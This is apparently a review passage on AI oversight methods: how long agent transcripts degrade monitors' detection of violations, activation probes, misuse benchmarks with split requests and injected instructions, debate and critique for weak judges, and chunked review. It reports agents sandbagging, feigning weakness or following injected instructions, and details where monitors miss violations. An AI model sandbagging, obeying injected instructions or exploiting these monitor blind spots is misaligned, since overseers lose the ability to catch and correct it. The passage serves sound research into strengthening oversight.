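Monitors had the most trouble with commands in the middle of a transcript, especially if they answered without thinking first. In the most extreme result, on the firewall set, a monitor that didn't think first caught only 5% of the violations when there were 500,000 tokens before the original transcript and 100,000 after it. Opus 4.6 with thinking turned on also got worse, but by much less.

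In that test, the violation came about five-sixths of the way through the input. Veseli and colleagues had found that models do better with late passages once the input fills most of the window, but a late position is not enough to prevent a miss. The delete command in the database session would be halfway through 600,000 tokens, an even less favorable position.

### What helped, and with which violations

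Giving the monitors a larger thinking budget usually raised recall, but Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra budget, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it on the firewall transcripts with text added in front.

Martin and Roger also had monitors review a session at several points, each time reading everything up to that point. A violation in the middle of the full transcript is then close to the end of what the monitor reads in at least one review. More frequent reviews caught more violations, but the monitor has to reread the earlier text each time. Each extra review also adds a chance of a false alarm, as each extra piece does when a transcript is divided, but the added risk is smaller here because the reviews share most of their text.

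The monitors could recognize the inserted commands if the transcript stopped right after them. The researchers therefore added a reminder to look for dangerous actions after every tool call. The reminders helped with the obvious commands but not with the firewall transcripts when there were 300,000 tokens on each side. They may make the monitor recheck nearby lines, which is enough only if one of those lines looks bad by itself.

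As a last remedy, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on inputs of 65,000 tokens, using two kinds of data. The first was real transcripts with artificial one-line violations. The second was generated records, such as a company's spending log, along with a policy on which employees need approval for which transactions.

| Remedy | Obvious inserted commands | Firewall transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
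| Reminder after every tool call | Higher recall | No improvement with 300,000 tokens on each side |
| Training on one-line violations | Much higher recall | No statistically significant improvement with text added in front |
| Training on spending logs and similar records | Slightly higher recall | Worse results with text added in front |

GPT-4.1 became much better at finding inserted commands after training (middle row), which gives some support to the view that long-context failure is a training problem. But Martin and Roger suspect that it mostly learned to notice commands that look out of place, and making the artificial records more varied didn't help. Still, the experiment is a weak test of what a developer could achieve, because GPT-4.1 is an old model that doesn't reason before it answers, and 65,000 tokens is less than a tenth of the length at which the other monitors struggled.

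### Reasons to be careful with the result

These monitors answered only yes or no, so Martin and Roger couldn't adjust a threshold at each length to keep the false positive rate constant. A monitor may become more reluctant to flag anything as transcripts get longer, which would lower both its recall and its false positive rate. If it gave scores, lowering the threshold could recover some of the recall. Martin and Roger didn't measure the false positive rate precisely, so this reluctance could explain part of the decline. Confirming a rate below 2% takes a lot of transcripts, because even a monitor that flagged none of 50 harmless transcripts could have a true rate of almost 6%. Martin and Roger trust their comparisons of one model at different lengths more than their comparisons between models.

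Apart from its length, the added text may also affect the result because it joins unrelated sessions, though the direction of this effect isn't obvious. The sudden change of project might make a monitor more likely to detect problems, but a real session with a dozen legitimate changes to firewall settings could be harder to review than anything in the test.

All the violations in the experiment were short. Martin and Roger expect that violations spread over the whole transcript could be even harder to detect, but they didn't test any. The argument for having a single reader review the whole transcript is strongest for spread-out violations, so this leaves a gap in the evidence for that approach. In the experiment, monitors that read the whole transcript missed short violations. A reader given only the part with the firewall command would be in much the same position as a monitor given the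 original short transcript, and those monitors did better. For short violations like this, the results favor dividing the transcript, as long as the company can keep the false alarms from all the pieces under control.

All three companies have since released newer models, and GPT-6 Astra's higher retrieval scores give some reason to expect improvement, but nobody seems to have published the same test on the newer models. Even if they do better on average, a particular monitor could still fail on longer sessions, since Xu found that results on short sessions did not predict which monitors would fail on longer ones.

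### Real sessions sorted by length

A benchmark from October 2026 uses examples that differ in length naturally. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduce AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find decisions that the user should have had a chance to check. Such a decision doesn't have to be a violation. The benchmark has three sets of 100 software-engineering examples:

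- In SpecGAP, the monitor gets a program and its documentation, from which the researchers have deleted about five requirements. It has to find what the program does that the documentation no longer mentions.
- In SilentSwap, the documentation is complete but the researchers have changed five of the program's behaviors. The program still passes its existing tests, and a new test for each change confirms that the behavior really is different.
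- FeedbackTrace consists of real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor gets only the record from before the objection. It has to identify the decision and cite one or two pieces of evidence.

FeedbackTrace comes closest to transcript review. In one of its examples, an agent's clean-up puts at risk saved data that the user wanted to keep, much as in the database session. Two human reviewers agreed on the correct answer in 93 of the 100 sessions.

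Sun and colleagues sorted each set into thirds by length and averaged the scores of GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The FeedbackTrace score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence. The SilentSwap score measures the overlap between the lines of code the monitor cited and the lines that changed. The last column gives the scores with an evidence graph, a way of reorganizing the input.

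| Set | Median length, shortest third | Median length, longest third | Score, shortest third | Score, longest third | Longest third with the graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FeedbackTrace | 9,468 tokens | 86,139 tokens | 0.667 | 0.422 | 0.530 |
| SilentSwap | 12,677 tokens | 31,862 tokens | 0.557 | 0.429 | 0.544 |

SpecGAP scores also fell with length, but by less. The drop on FeedbackTrace looks large, but each third contains only 33 or 34 sessions, and for a single monitor, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 4% of the time.

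Even a much larger sample could not show that length caused the drop, because people tend to need long sessions for complicated work, where decisions may be harder to judge at any length. Suppose a monitor finds the evidence in 70% of simple tasks and 40% of complicated ones, regardless of length. If 90% of the short sessions are simple but only 10% of the long ones are, the monitor will find the evidence in 67% of the short sessions and 43% of the long ones. The mix of tasks alone would then produce almost exactly the observed decline.

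The scoring also depends on length. A monitor that picks two pieces of evidence at random has a 10% chance of including the right one if there are 20 to choose from, but a 1% chance if there are 200.

The FeedbackTrace data could support a better comparison. Sun and colleagues prepared two versions of each session, one starting at the user's first request and the other at the last request before the objection. Running a monitor on both would keep the decision the same and vary only the amount of text before it, but the shorter version might lack an earlier instruction that explains why the decision matters. Adding unrelated text avoids that problem but produces transcripts that no agent would have written, so the two tests are most useful together.

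### How the evidence graph reorganizes a transcript

The graph is an attempt to help monitors without training them. An ordinary program builds it, with no language model involved:

1. It divides the transcript into pieces of evidence. Each is either a paragraph of the agent's reply or a tool call with its result, and each keeps a label that identifies its place in the original.
2. It groups these pieces into behaviors, which consist of a user's demand, the agent's action and the agent's response.
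3. It groups the behaviors by task and links a task to any earlier task that it explicitly refers to.

The monitor then reads the transcript arranged by task, with the original evidence and its position still attached. If the user in the database session had switched between the sign-up page and other jobs, all the work on the sign-up page would appear together, even if it was done hours apart.

All eight models that Sun and colleagues tested found evidence in more FeedbackTrace sessions with the graph than without it, by 3 to 12 percentage points. In the longest third of sessions, all three monitors improved, and their average rose by almost 11 points, which recovered 44% of the difference between the shortest and longest sessions. The benefit was less consistent in shorter sessions. Kimi K3 did slightly worse with the graph in the shortest third, as did GPT-5.6 Luna in the middle third.

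The arrangement itself seems to matter. When the researchers kept the same behaviors and evidence but removed the grouping by task and the links, the share of sessions in which the three monitors found evidence fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. Rearranging a transcript is useful for oversight because a company doesn't have to decide in advance which parts to discard. But the links rely on explicit references, so if the agent changes what "test" means in one task and runs a clean-up script in another, the graph may not connect the two unless the transcript explicitly links them.

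A separate test measured false alarms on 50 FeedbackTrace sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the first group and 88% of the second, so its flags carried almost no information. The graph changed these figures only slightly, to 94% and 84%. It helped GLM-5.3 more, raising the share flagged from 46% to 54% in the first group and lowering it from 36% to 16% in the second. But even 16% is eight times the false positive rate that Martin and Roger allowed. The comparison is a little unfair, because it is often harder to tell whether a user would want to know about a decision than whether an agent has disabled a firewall.

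Sun and colleagues examined the failures that remained with the graph. The three monitors failed on more than half of the FeedbackTrace sessions, and the necessary evidence was in the input every time, so these failures weren't caused by truncated records. The monitors may have overlooked the evidence, or used it and drawn the wrong conclusion. Luna ran without reasoning and the other two ran with low reasoning. Given how much thinking helped Opus 4.6, these scores may underestimate what the same models can do.

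### Probes that worked only on short inputs

Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations instead of reading text. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each token. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and the reasons are easier to trace in a probe than in a full language model.

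The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average. If *x*ⱼ stands for the activations at token *j* and *w* for the weights that the probe has learned, the result for an input of *n* tokens is

score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ.

Suppose the probe flags any input with an average token score above 0. A harmful request of 500 tokens that each score 5 has an average of 5. Adding 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1 lowers the average to about −0.997, so the probe no longer flags the input. Attention probes instead use a weighted average, with weights from a softmax, but the irrelevant tokens can still outweigh the relevant ones.

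Taking the highest token score solves this problem but creates another. Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score. An input of *n* such tokens then causes a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*,

which is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise design that computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but a single stray token has less influence. The table compares these designs with prompted Gemini models that read the same long inputs. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

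| Monitor | Long harmful inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt | 13.4% | 0.2% |
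| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Training the attention probe on long inputs reduced its misses from 88% to about 1%, which is good evidence that training can fix some failures on long inputs. However, training on long inputs was 22 times as expensive, and the ten-token design came close to the same result after training only on short inputs.

Two of the prompted models, Flash and Pro, did no worse on the long inputs than on the short ones, where they missed 8.6% and 16.0% of harmful requests. Flash Lite, which missed 11.4% of the short ones, did far worse on the long ones. The short and long sets contained different requests, so the small differences for Flash and Pro may not be due to length. The long inputs may also have been relatively easy. Kramár and colleagues put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code, and a request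 for help with an attack is easier to spot in a mass of code than one command among thousands.

These probes classify what users ask for, not what agents do. They also had trouble when the harm developed over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of such conversations, although its training data included some. A model's activations at one token already reflect the earlier text, so the probe isn't limited to the information in ten tokens. But the model may not have represented the connection between the turns in a form the probe could use.

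Google DeepMind has used these findings in probes that monitor Gemini for its users. A probe can also classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

### What the monitor reads and what it rates

A monitor's results also depend on which messages it receives and what it has to rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares 17 configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. In some of the harmful transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, the agent follows a malicious instruction contained in text that a tool returns.

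The table gives results for four configurations of one model, Gemma 4 26B, with a false positive rate of at most 10%. "In time" means the first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the goal. The recall and timing columns can use different thresholds.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Split requests: recall | Split requests: in time | Injected instructions: recall | Injected instructions: in time |
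| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The full history | The intent behind the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| The full history | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotations that a model picked from the history | How suspicious the agent is | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

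Giving the monitor the full history raised recall by about 16 points on split requests and 18 on injected instructions when it rated the agent's action, which supports the view that a reader needs the earlier steps. But the full history was almost useless against injected instructions when the monitor rated the intent behind the tasks. The harmless transcripts in that part of the benchmark also contain a malicious instruction, which the agent ignores. A monitor that rates the whole conversation reacts to the instruction whether or not the agent follows it. Even at its strictest threshold, the monitor flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts.

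For split requests, the timing figures are low almost entirely because monitors flagged too early, often on preparatory steps that had not yet caused any harm. The figures may still be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for the results. With thresholds chosen on separate transcripts, the share of flags in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

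In one part of the benchmark, the researchers inserted harmless requests between the steps of a split-up goal, which raised the average length of a harmful transcript from about 30 messages to 42. Recall fell by 1 to 5 points in every configuration of Gemma 4. Both the drop and the added length are small, and a model wrote new agent replies for the longer versions, so length was not the only change. The result still suggests that related steps become slightly harder to connect when other work separates them, which Martin and Roger could not test with their short violations.

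These transcripts are short and artificial. A single Gemma model wrote all the replies and tool results that the researchers added to existing material, and a model also labeled where the harm begins in the split-request transcripts. A second model labeled 40 of these and chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of cases. The 10% false positive rate is also high for a company that reviews thousands of sessions. At 2%, the limit in Martin and Roger's tests, only one of the six combinations of configuration and misuse type in the first three rows had a usable threshold.

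## Whether longer debates and critique chains help the judge

A debate judge, unlike a monitor, gets help from two debaters who have already searched the record. If their first exchange doesn't settle the question, a second one might. Suppose Alice says that the clean-up script in the coding session ran only on "test". Bob may need a second turn to quote the settings file that made "test" point to the live database. But Alice also gets a second turn, and she can use it to raise a doubtful objection or repeat herself at greater length, which gives the judge more text to weigh.

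A simple model shows how these effects compete. Suppose the honest debater has a probability *h* of producing decisive evidence in each round. Suppose also that the growing text makes the judge less likely to use that evidence correctly, so that after *t* rounds the probability is *u*^*t*. If the judge otherwise guesses between two answers, the chance of a correct verdict is

½ + ½ [1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*] *u*^*t*.

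With *h* at 50% and *u* at 95%, accuracy rises from 74% after one round to 88% after four, then falls to 80% after ten. With a weaker judge (*u* at 80%), accuracy peaks at 74% after two rounds. The best length for a debate would therefore depend on the judge.

### Debates about stories the judge couldn't read

In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, human judges decided when to stop. If *p* was the probability they gave to the correct answer and *t* the number of extra rounds they asked for, their score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. Under this rule, a judge who is 90% sure should continue if another round would make them about 92% sure. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and judges were right 84% of the time. In consultancy, where a single expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time, judges were right 74% of the time.

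Some judges ended debates too soon. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's latest reasoning. This suggests that requiring at least two rounds would help, but there were only about 24 mistakes in all. Comparing long debates with short ones wouldn't show whether extra rounds help, because judges probably asked for more rounds when the question was hard.

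Extra rounds helped the judge less when GPT-4 debated than when people did. Over a third of the text GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. On average, a round between people gave the judge 0.09 bits of information, equivalent to going from 50% to 53% confidence in the correct answer, while a round between GPT-4 debaters gave almost none.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied the number of debate rounds in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debates were about stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations. In the main experiment, which had three rounds and a limit of 900 words in total, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. In a further test, GPT-4-Turbo debated 400 questions for up to six rounds, and model judges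 were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate as a judge in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after the second round, much as the simple model predicts.

The debaters may be partly to blame when extra rounds don't help the judge. In 67% of the debates where human judges chose the wrong answer, poor quotations by the debater arguing for the correct answer contributed to the mistake. Often the story contained a line that would have settled the question, but that debater quoted something else or repeated an earlier quotation. More rounds help little unless the honest debater uses them to present new evidence.

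*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared three rounds of debate with one on a wider range of tasks and found no significant difference. In three of its nine tasks, a source text was hidden from the judge, and the longest of these texts were stories of about 5,000 tokens. The other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, had no hidden text. The researchers read 12 debates on logic problems that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Another round would only have repeated what the judge had already been told.

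In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models discussed a question by exchanging feedback for one to five rounds. Their final accuracy was highest after one round, at 79.7%. In longer discussions, one of the models sometimes got stuck and made no further progress.

Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 92.5% of the time when it read the whole story, compared with 75.6% when it judged a debate about the story. Reading the source worked better than judging a debate, but this result only applies to texts short enough for a model to read without much trouble.

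### A critic whose claims the judge can check

When the judge cannot read the story being debated, an extra turn can help the judge just by revealing another passage. Elasky and colleagues showed the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer, so their results are better evidence of whether argument itself helps.

The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a model can work out the rule behind a set of colored grids. A proposer writes an answer. A critic then agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons, and the proposer and critic make two rounds of speeches. A weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. It is called "open" because the proposer chooses the answer itself, so it doesn't have to defend a claim it thinks is false.

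The main measure is macro-F1. For right answers and wrong answers separately, the researchers calculate

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct and *R* is the share of such answers that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. It penalizes a judge that approves everything. Qwen3.5-122B solved about 74% of the programming problems, so a judge that approved every answer would have 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 42%.

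The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did some of its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
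| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at recognizing wrong answers than the judge is alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two.

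One programming problem asks for a tree with a given total size. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program also accepted 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic explained the smallest total, the judge constructed a new test that the program failed. On another problem, the critic correctly warned the gpt-oss judge that the program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special case for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence.

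When debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. Such approvals fell by 7 to 10 points as a share of all cases. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. Giving the judge two independent consultants instead of one did not significantly change macro-F1 for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable ones, and a single model labeled whether judges had checked anything. A simpler judge prompt cut the improvement in the first row from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the original prompt but Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the improvement was only 3.3 points, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic and about the same with one. Debate may add less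 as judges improve, unless critics improve too.

### What each added turn contributed

Elasky and colleagues also had judges decide after seeing only the answer, or only the answer and the critic's first statement. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Answer and critique | Answer, critique and two rounds of speeches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
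| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

The critique lowered the error rate by 10 to 17 points in the three pairings where debate helped. Later speeches changed it by at most about one point in any pairing. On the programming problems in the first row, they changed only 36 of 976 verdicts, so they can't have had a large effect in either direction. With only about 120 puzzles, a gain of a few points on those would be easy to miss.

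The speeches made the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more lenient but barely changed its error rate. They changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to approval. For the larger Qwen pairing, the speeches roughly doubled the tokens per problem and nearly tripled the cost.

A reply should be most useful when the critic is wrong. On the programming problems, critics rejected a correct answer in 3% to 11% of cases. But critics did not always accept the proposer's correction. In one puzzle, a critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its objection. In a programming problem, a critic skipped a step when tracing the code, then gave the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the error.

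In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, although their own answers were harder to criticize. Wen and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 with recursive self-critique, in which a model criticizes an answer, then the critique, then the critique of that critique, in the hope that each level is easier to judge than the one before.

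In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the first critique provided nearly all the benefit. This is only indirect evidence about deeper critique chains, because the proposer's speeches defended the answer as well as criticizing the critic, and both sides spoke at the same time, so replies had to wait until the next round. A judge of a deeper chain also needs most of the earlier levels to understand the latest one, so the text accumulates even if each critique is short. Extra turns could still be valuable in training, where models might learn to use them better, but neither this study nor the earlier ones on the number of rounds tested that.

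### Which answer comes first and who speaks last

A judge can prefer an answer because of its position in the comparison. Researchers test for this by swapping the labels A and B and having the judge reread the same arguments. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is A and 60% when it is B. Its average accuracy of 75% hides the label's effect on many verdicts.

Khan and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two answers could greatly change a model judge's accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias, while GPT-4-Turbo's was similar to that of human judges in debates. A version of GPT-4 without chat training chose A every time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap while remaining more than 98% confident, so its confidence doesn't reliably show which verdicts depend on the order. GPT-4-Turbo also preferred longer arguments, so the researchers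 imposed strict word limits. Without them, a debater could gain an advantage in a long debate just by writing more.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that judges often had a stronger position bias in debates than in other formats. Judging in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, so the paper recommends randomizing the order. That is enough for an experiment that measures an average, but if a company has to decide whether one agent deleted customer data, randomizing would leave the verdict partly to chance. Judging the case in both orders would at least show whether the verdict depends on the order.

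Speaking last can also be an advantage. In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge 22 debates from university competitions three times each. Every debate had four teams and eight speeches. GPT-4 chose the team that spoke last in 56 of 66 verdicts and never chose either of the two teams that spoke in the first half. The last team had been among the winners in only 6 of the 22 debates. The researchers suspect that the last team seems more convincing because it can answer everyone else and nobody can answer it. GPT-4 might also have given too much weight to the end of a long input, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

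Speaking last doesn't always have this effect. In the much shorter debates in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, judges did about equally well whether the debaters took turns or spoke at the same time. Having both sides submit their final speeches at the same time is still an easy precaution.

All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be less biased. The 2026 results from Elasky and colleagues don't show whether they are, because the judges in that study decide whether a single answer is correct instead of choosing between two.

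### Judging a debate one speech at a time

The competition debates ran from 13,571 to 17,089 tokens, and the version of GPT-3.5 that Liang and colleagues used could take in 16,385. With room also needed for instructions and a verdict, most of the debates did not fit. Their system, Debatrix, therefore has the model analyze one speech at a time. If *s*ᵢ is the *i*th speech and *a*ᵢ the model's analysis of it, then

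*a*ᵢ = analysis of *s*ᵢ, given *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁.

After the last speech, the model reads all the analyses, but not the speeches, and chooses a winner. Debatrix runs this process separately for argument, sources, language and how well the teams answer each other, then combines the results.

In these debates, an analysis was about one-sixth as long as a speech. When the model reached the eighth speech, it had to read that speech and seven analyses, or about 4,100 tokens, instead of all 15,000. The table shows the results for 66 verdicts.

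| Model and method | Verdicts completed | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, whole debate at once | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, one speech at a time | 66 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5, one speech at a time, separate criteria (Debatrix) | 66 | 34 |
| The same, but with earlier speeches in full | 44 | 24 |
| GPT-4, whole debate at once | 66 | 23 |

The running analysis made the debates fit into the window, but the accuracy is less impressive than it looks because 16 of the 22 debates had two winning teams, and choosing either one counted as correct. Random guessing would get about 28 verdicts right, and always choosing the second team to speak would get 48. Debatrix was only slightly better than random guessing, and GPT-4 was worse.

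The evidence from 100 shorter online debates, which averaged about 4,300 tokens, is more encouraging. Debatrix had an error score of about 42 (lower is better), while GPT-3.5 scored 50 or 51 when it read each debate all at once. Always declaring a tie would score 48.

Like the summaries of books, an analysis can leave out a detail that becomes important only later, such as Bob's mention of an edited settings file in his first speech. Debatrix can retrieve relevant parts of earlier speeches, but the researchers did not use that feature in their tests. Losing such details may have mattered little in these debates. When the model was given the earlier speeches in full, it was right in 55% of the verdicts it completed, compared with 52% for Debatrix, though the debates it completed were probably the shorter ones.

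For much longer records, rereading the analyses becomes expensive. With *N* speeches of *x* tokens and analyses of *y* tokens, one run of the process reads about

*Nx* + *yN*(*N* + 1)/2

tokens. For eight speeches and *y* = *x*/6, that is 1.75 times the length of the debate. For 800 speeches, it would be about 68 times the length.

### From short debates to long transcripts

No study seems to have compared short debates with debates as long as a long agent transcript. If Khan and colleagues kept their limit of 150 words per argument, their six-round debates had at most 1,800 words, or about 2,400 tokens. At that rate, a debate would need 250 rounds to reach 100,000 tokens. The competition debates were longer but all of similar length. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the model calls in a full debate averaged 36,000 to 108,000 tokens in total, but the judge read only part of that. Elasky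 and colleagues did not examine whether the length of the problem or the answer changed the judge's verdicts.

Martin and Roger's monitoring results don't directly show how well a debate judge would do, because a debater can quote the dangerous command. A judge who reads only the quotation and a few surrounding lines should avoid much of the difficulty of a long transcript, at least when the violation is visible in those lines. But no quotation can show that the agent never asked for permission, so a judge who has to confirm this could miss things just as a monitor can.

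The debaters still have to read the whole session, and a critic given 500,000 tokens would probably overlook some violations, as the monitors did. The effect on how much debate helps the judge is harder to predict. If the judge also reads the session and gets worse faster than the critic as it gets longer, the critic's advantage grows. If both miss the same command, the critic can't point it out, and more rounds of argument won't help unless someone searches the record again.

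For the same reason, the finding about rebuttals may not carry over to long sessions. A critic can examine the whole answer to a programming problem before its first statement, but in a long session a second turn could give it time to look for evidence it missed. A tester could plant the same violations in sessions of 10,000 and 500,000 tokens and compare debates with and without rebuttals, letting the debaters search again before each speech. If rebuttals help only in the longer sessions, the new searches are a more likely reason than the extra argument. The tester could check this by giving the critic the same number of searches before a single statement.

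## Whether excerpts and summaries keep the evidence a reviewer needs

If a monitor overlooks a delete command in a 600,000-token session but would notice it in a 10,000-token excerpt, a company has good reason to shorten what the monitor reads. The company can score the session in pieces, have a model copy out the important passages, replace long stretches with summaries, or let the monitor search the session with code. But any of these methods can drop the line that would have revealed the violation.

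### Scoring a transcript in pieces

In chunked review, a program cuts the transcript into pieces, a monitor scores each piece without seeing the others, and the program keeps the highest score. If that score reaches a threshold, a person looks at the session.

A small team tested this in August 2026 during a 30-hour research sprint. They used 553 transcripts from MALT, a dataset of agent runs from the evaluation organization METR. The agent was sandbagging, or doing less than it could, in 260 transcripts, and the other 293 were harmless. GPT-4.1 mini scored each piece of 20 consecutive messages from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50, and scored each transcript as a whole. No transcript was longer than 150,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the model's context window.

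Chunked review caught many of the transcripts that the whole-transcript monitor missed. It caught about 93% of the missed transcripts in which the agent deliberately solved only part of a problem, 86% of those in which the agent pretended to be a weaker model, and 45% of those in which it refused to do the work. It barely helped with sabotage. Neither method caught any of the 17 transcripts in which the agent gave up while it still had resources left, or any of 53 in another category. The whole-transcript monitor did better on only one transcript.

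Length may explain only part of the gain, because chunked review also did better on the shorter transcripts. A monitor that scores ten pieces separately uses more computation than one that scores the whole transcript once, and the highest of ten scores is more likely to reach 50 than a single score. That would normally cause more false alarms, but chunked review raised none on the 293 harmless transcripts. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%.

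The team tried only one inexpensive monitor, one piece size and one threshold. In most of the sandbagging transcripts, a prompt had told the agent to sandbag. The team removed the prompt before the review, but an agent told to sandbag may still be easier to spot than one that sandbags without being told to. Giving up was the only unprompted behavior in the test, and both methods missed it every time.

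### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability *f*, and its errors on different pieces are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless transcript of *k* pieces is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* at 1% and 50 pieces, this is 39.5%. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, almost 4,000 of the 9,980 harmless ones would raise an alarm. To keep the total at 2%, the company needs

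*f* = 1 − 0.98^(1/50) ≈ 0.04%.

Raising the threshold that far loses the company more recall when the violation stands out less clearly. Suppose the scores of harmless pieces follow a bell curve, and the scores of pieces with a violation follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations.

| Pieces in the transcript | Total false alarms if *f* is 1% | *f* needed for a total of 2% | Chance of catching the piece with the violation at that *f* |
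| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 83% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.4% | 64% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.04% | 36% |
| 650 | 99.9% | 0.003% | 16% |

The last row is the 13-million-token research run split into pieces of 20,000 tokens. Splitting reduces the detection of blatant violations much less. If the shift is five standard deviations instead of three, going from one piece to 50 lowers the chance of catching a violation only from 99.8% to 95%. Violations should also stand out more in shorter pieces, which the table doesn't account for. Chunked review is worthwhile when this gain exceeds the loss from the higher threshold.

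A monitor's errors on one transcript probably aren't independent. If it flags a routine clean-up of a test database as a violation, it will tend to flag the agent's other clean-ups too. The false alarms then fall on fewer transcripts, so the share of harmless transcripts flagged is lower than the formula gives. If the monitor always flags either every piece of a transcript or none, that share is just 1%. It therefore makes sense to measure false alarms on whole transcripts. A run of 149 harmless transcripts without an alarm would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%.

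Adding a second monitor may reduce recall less than raising the threshold does. Suppose a stronger monitor rereads each flagged piece and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. With 50 pieces and *f* at 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 39.5% to 2.5%. If the second monitor also rejects 5% of the real violations, recall falls by only a twentieth. This works less well if both monitors make the same mistakes.

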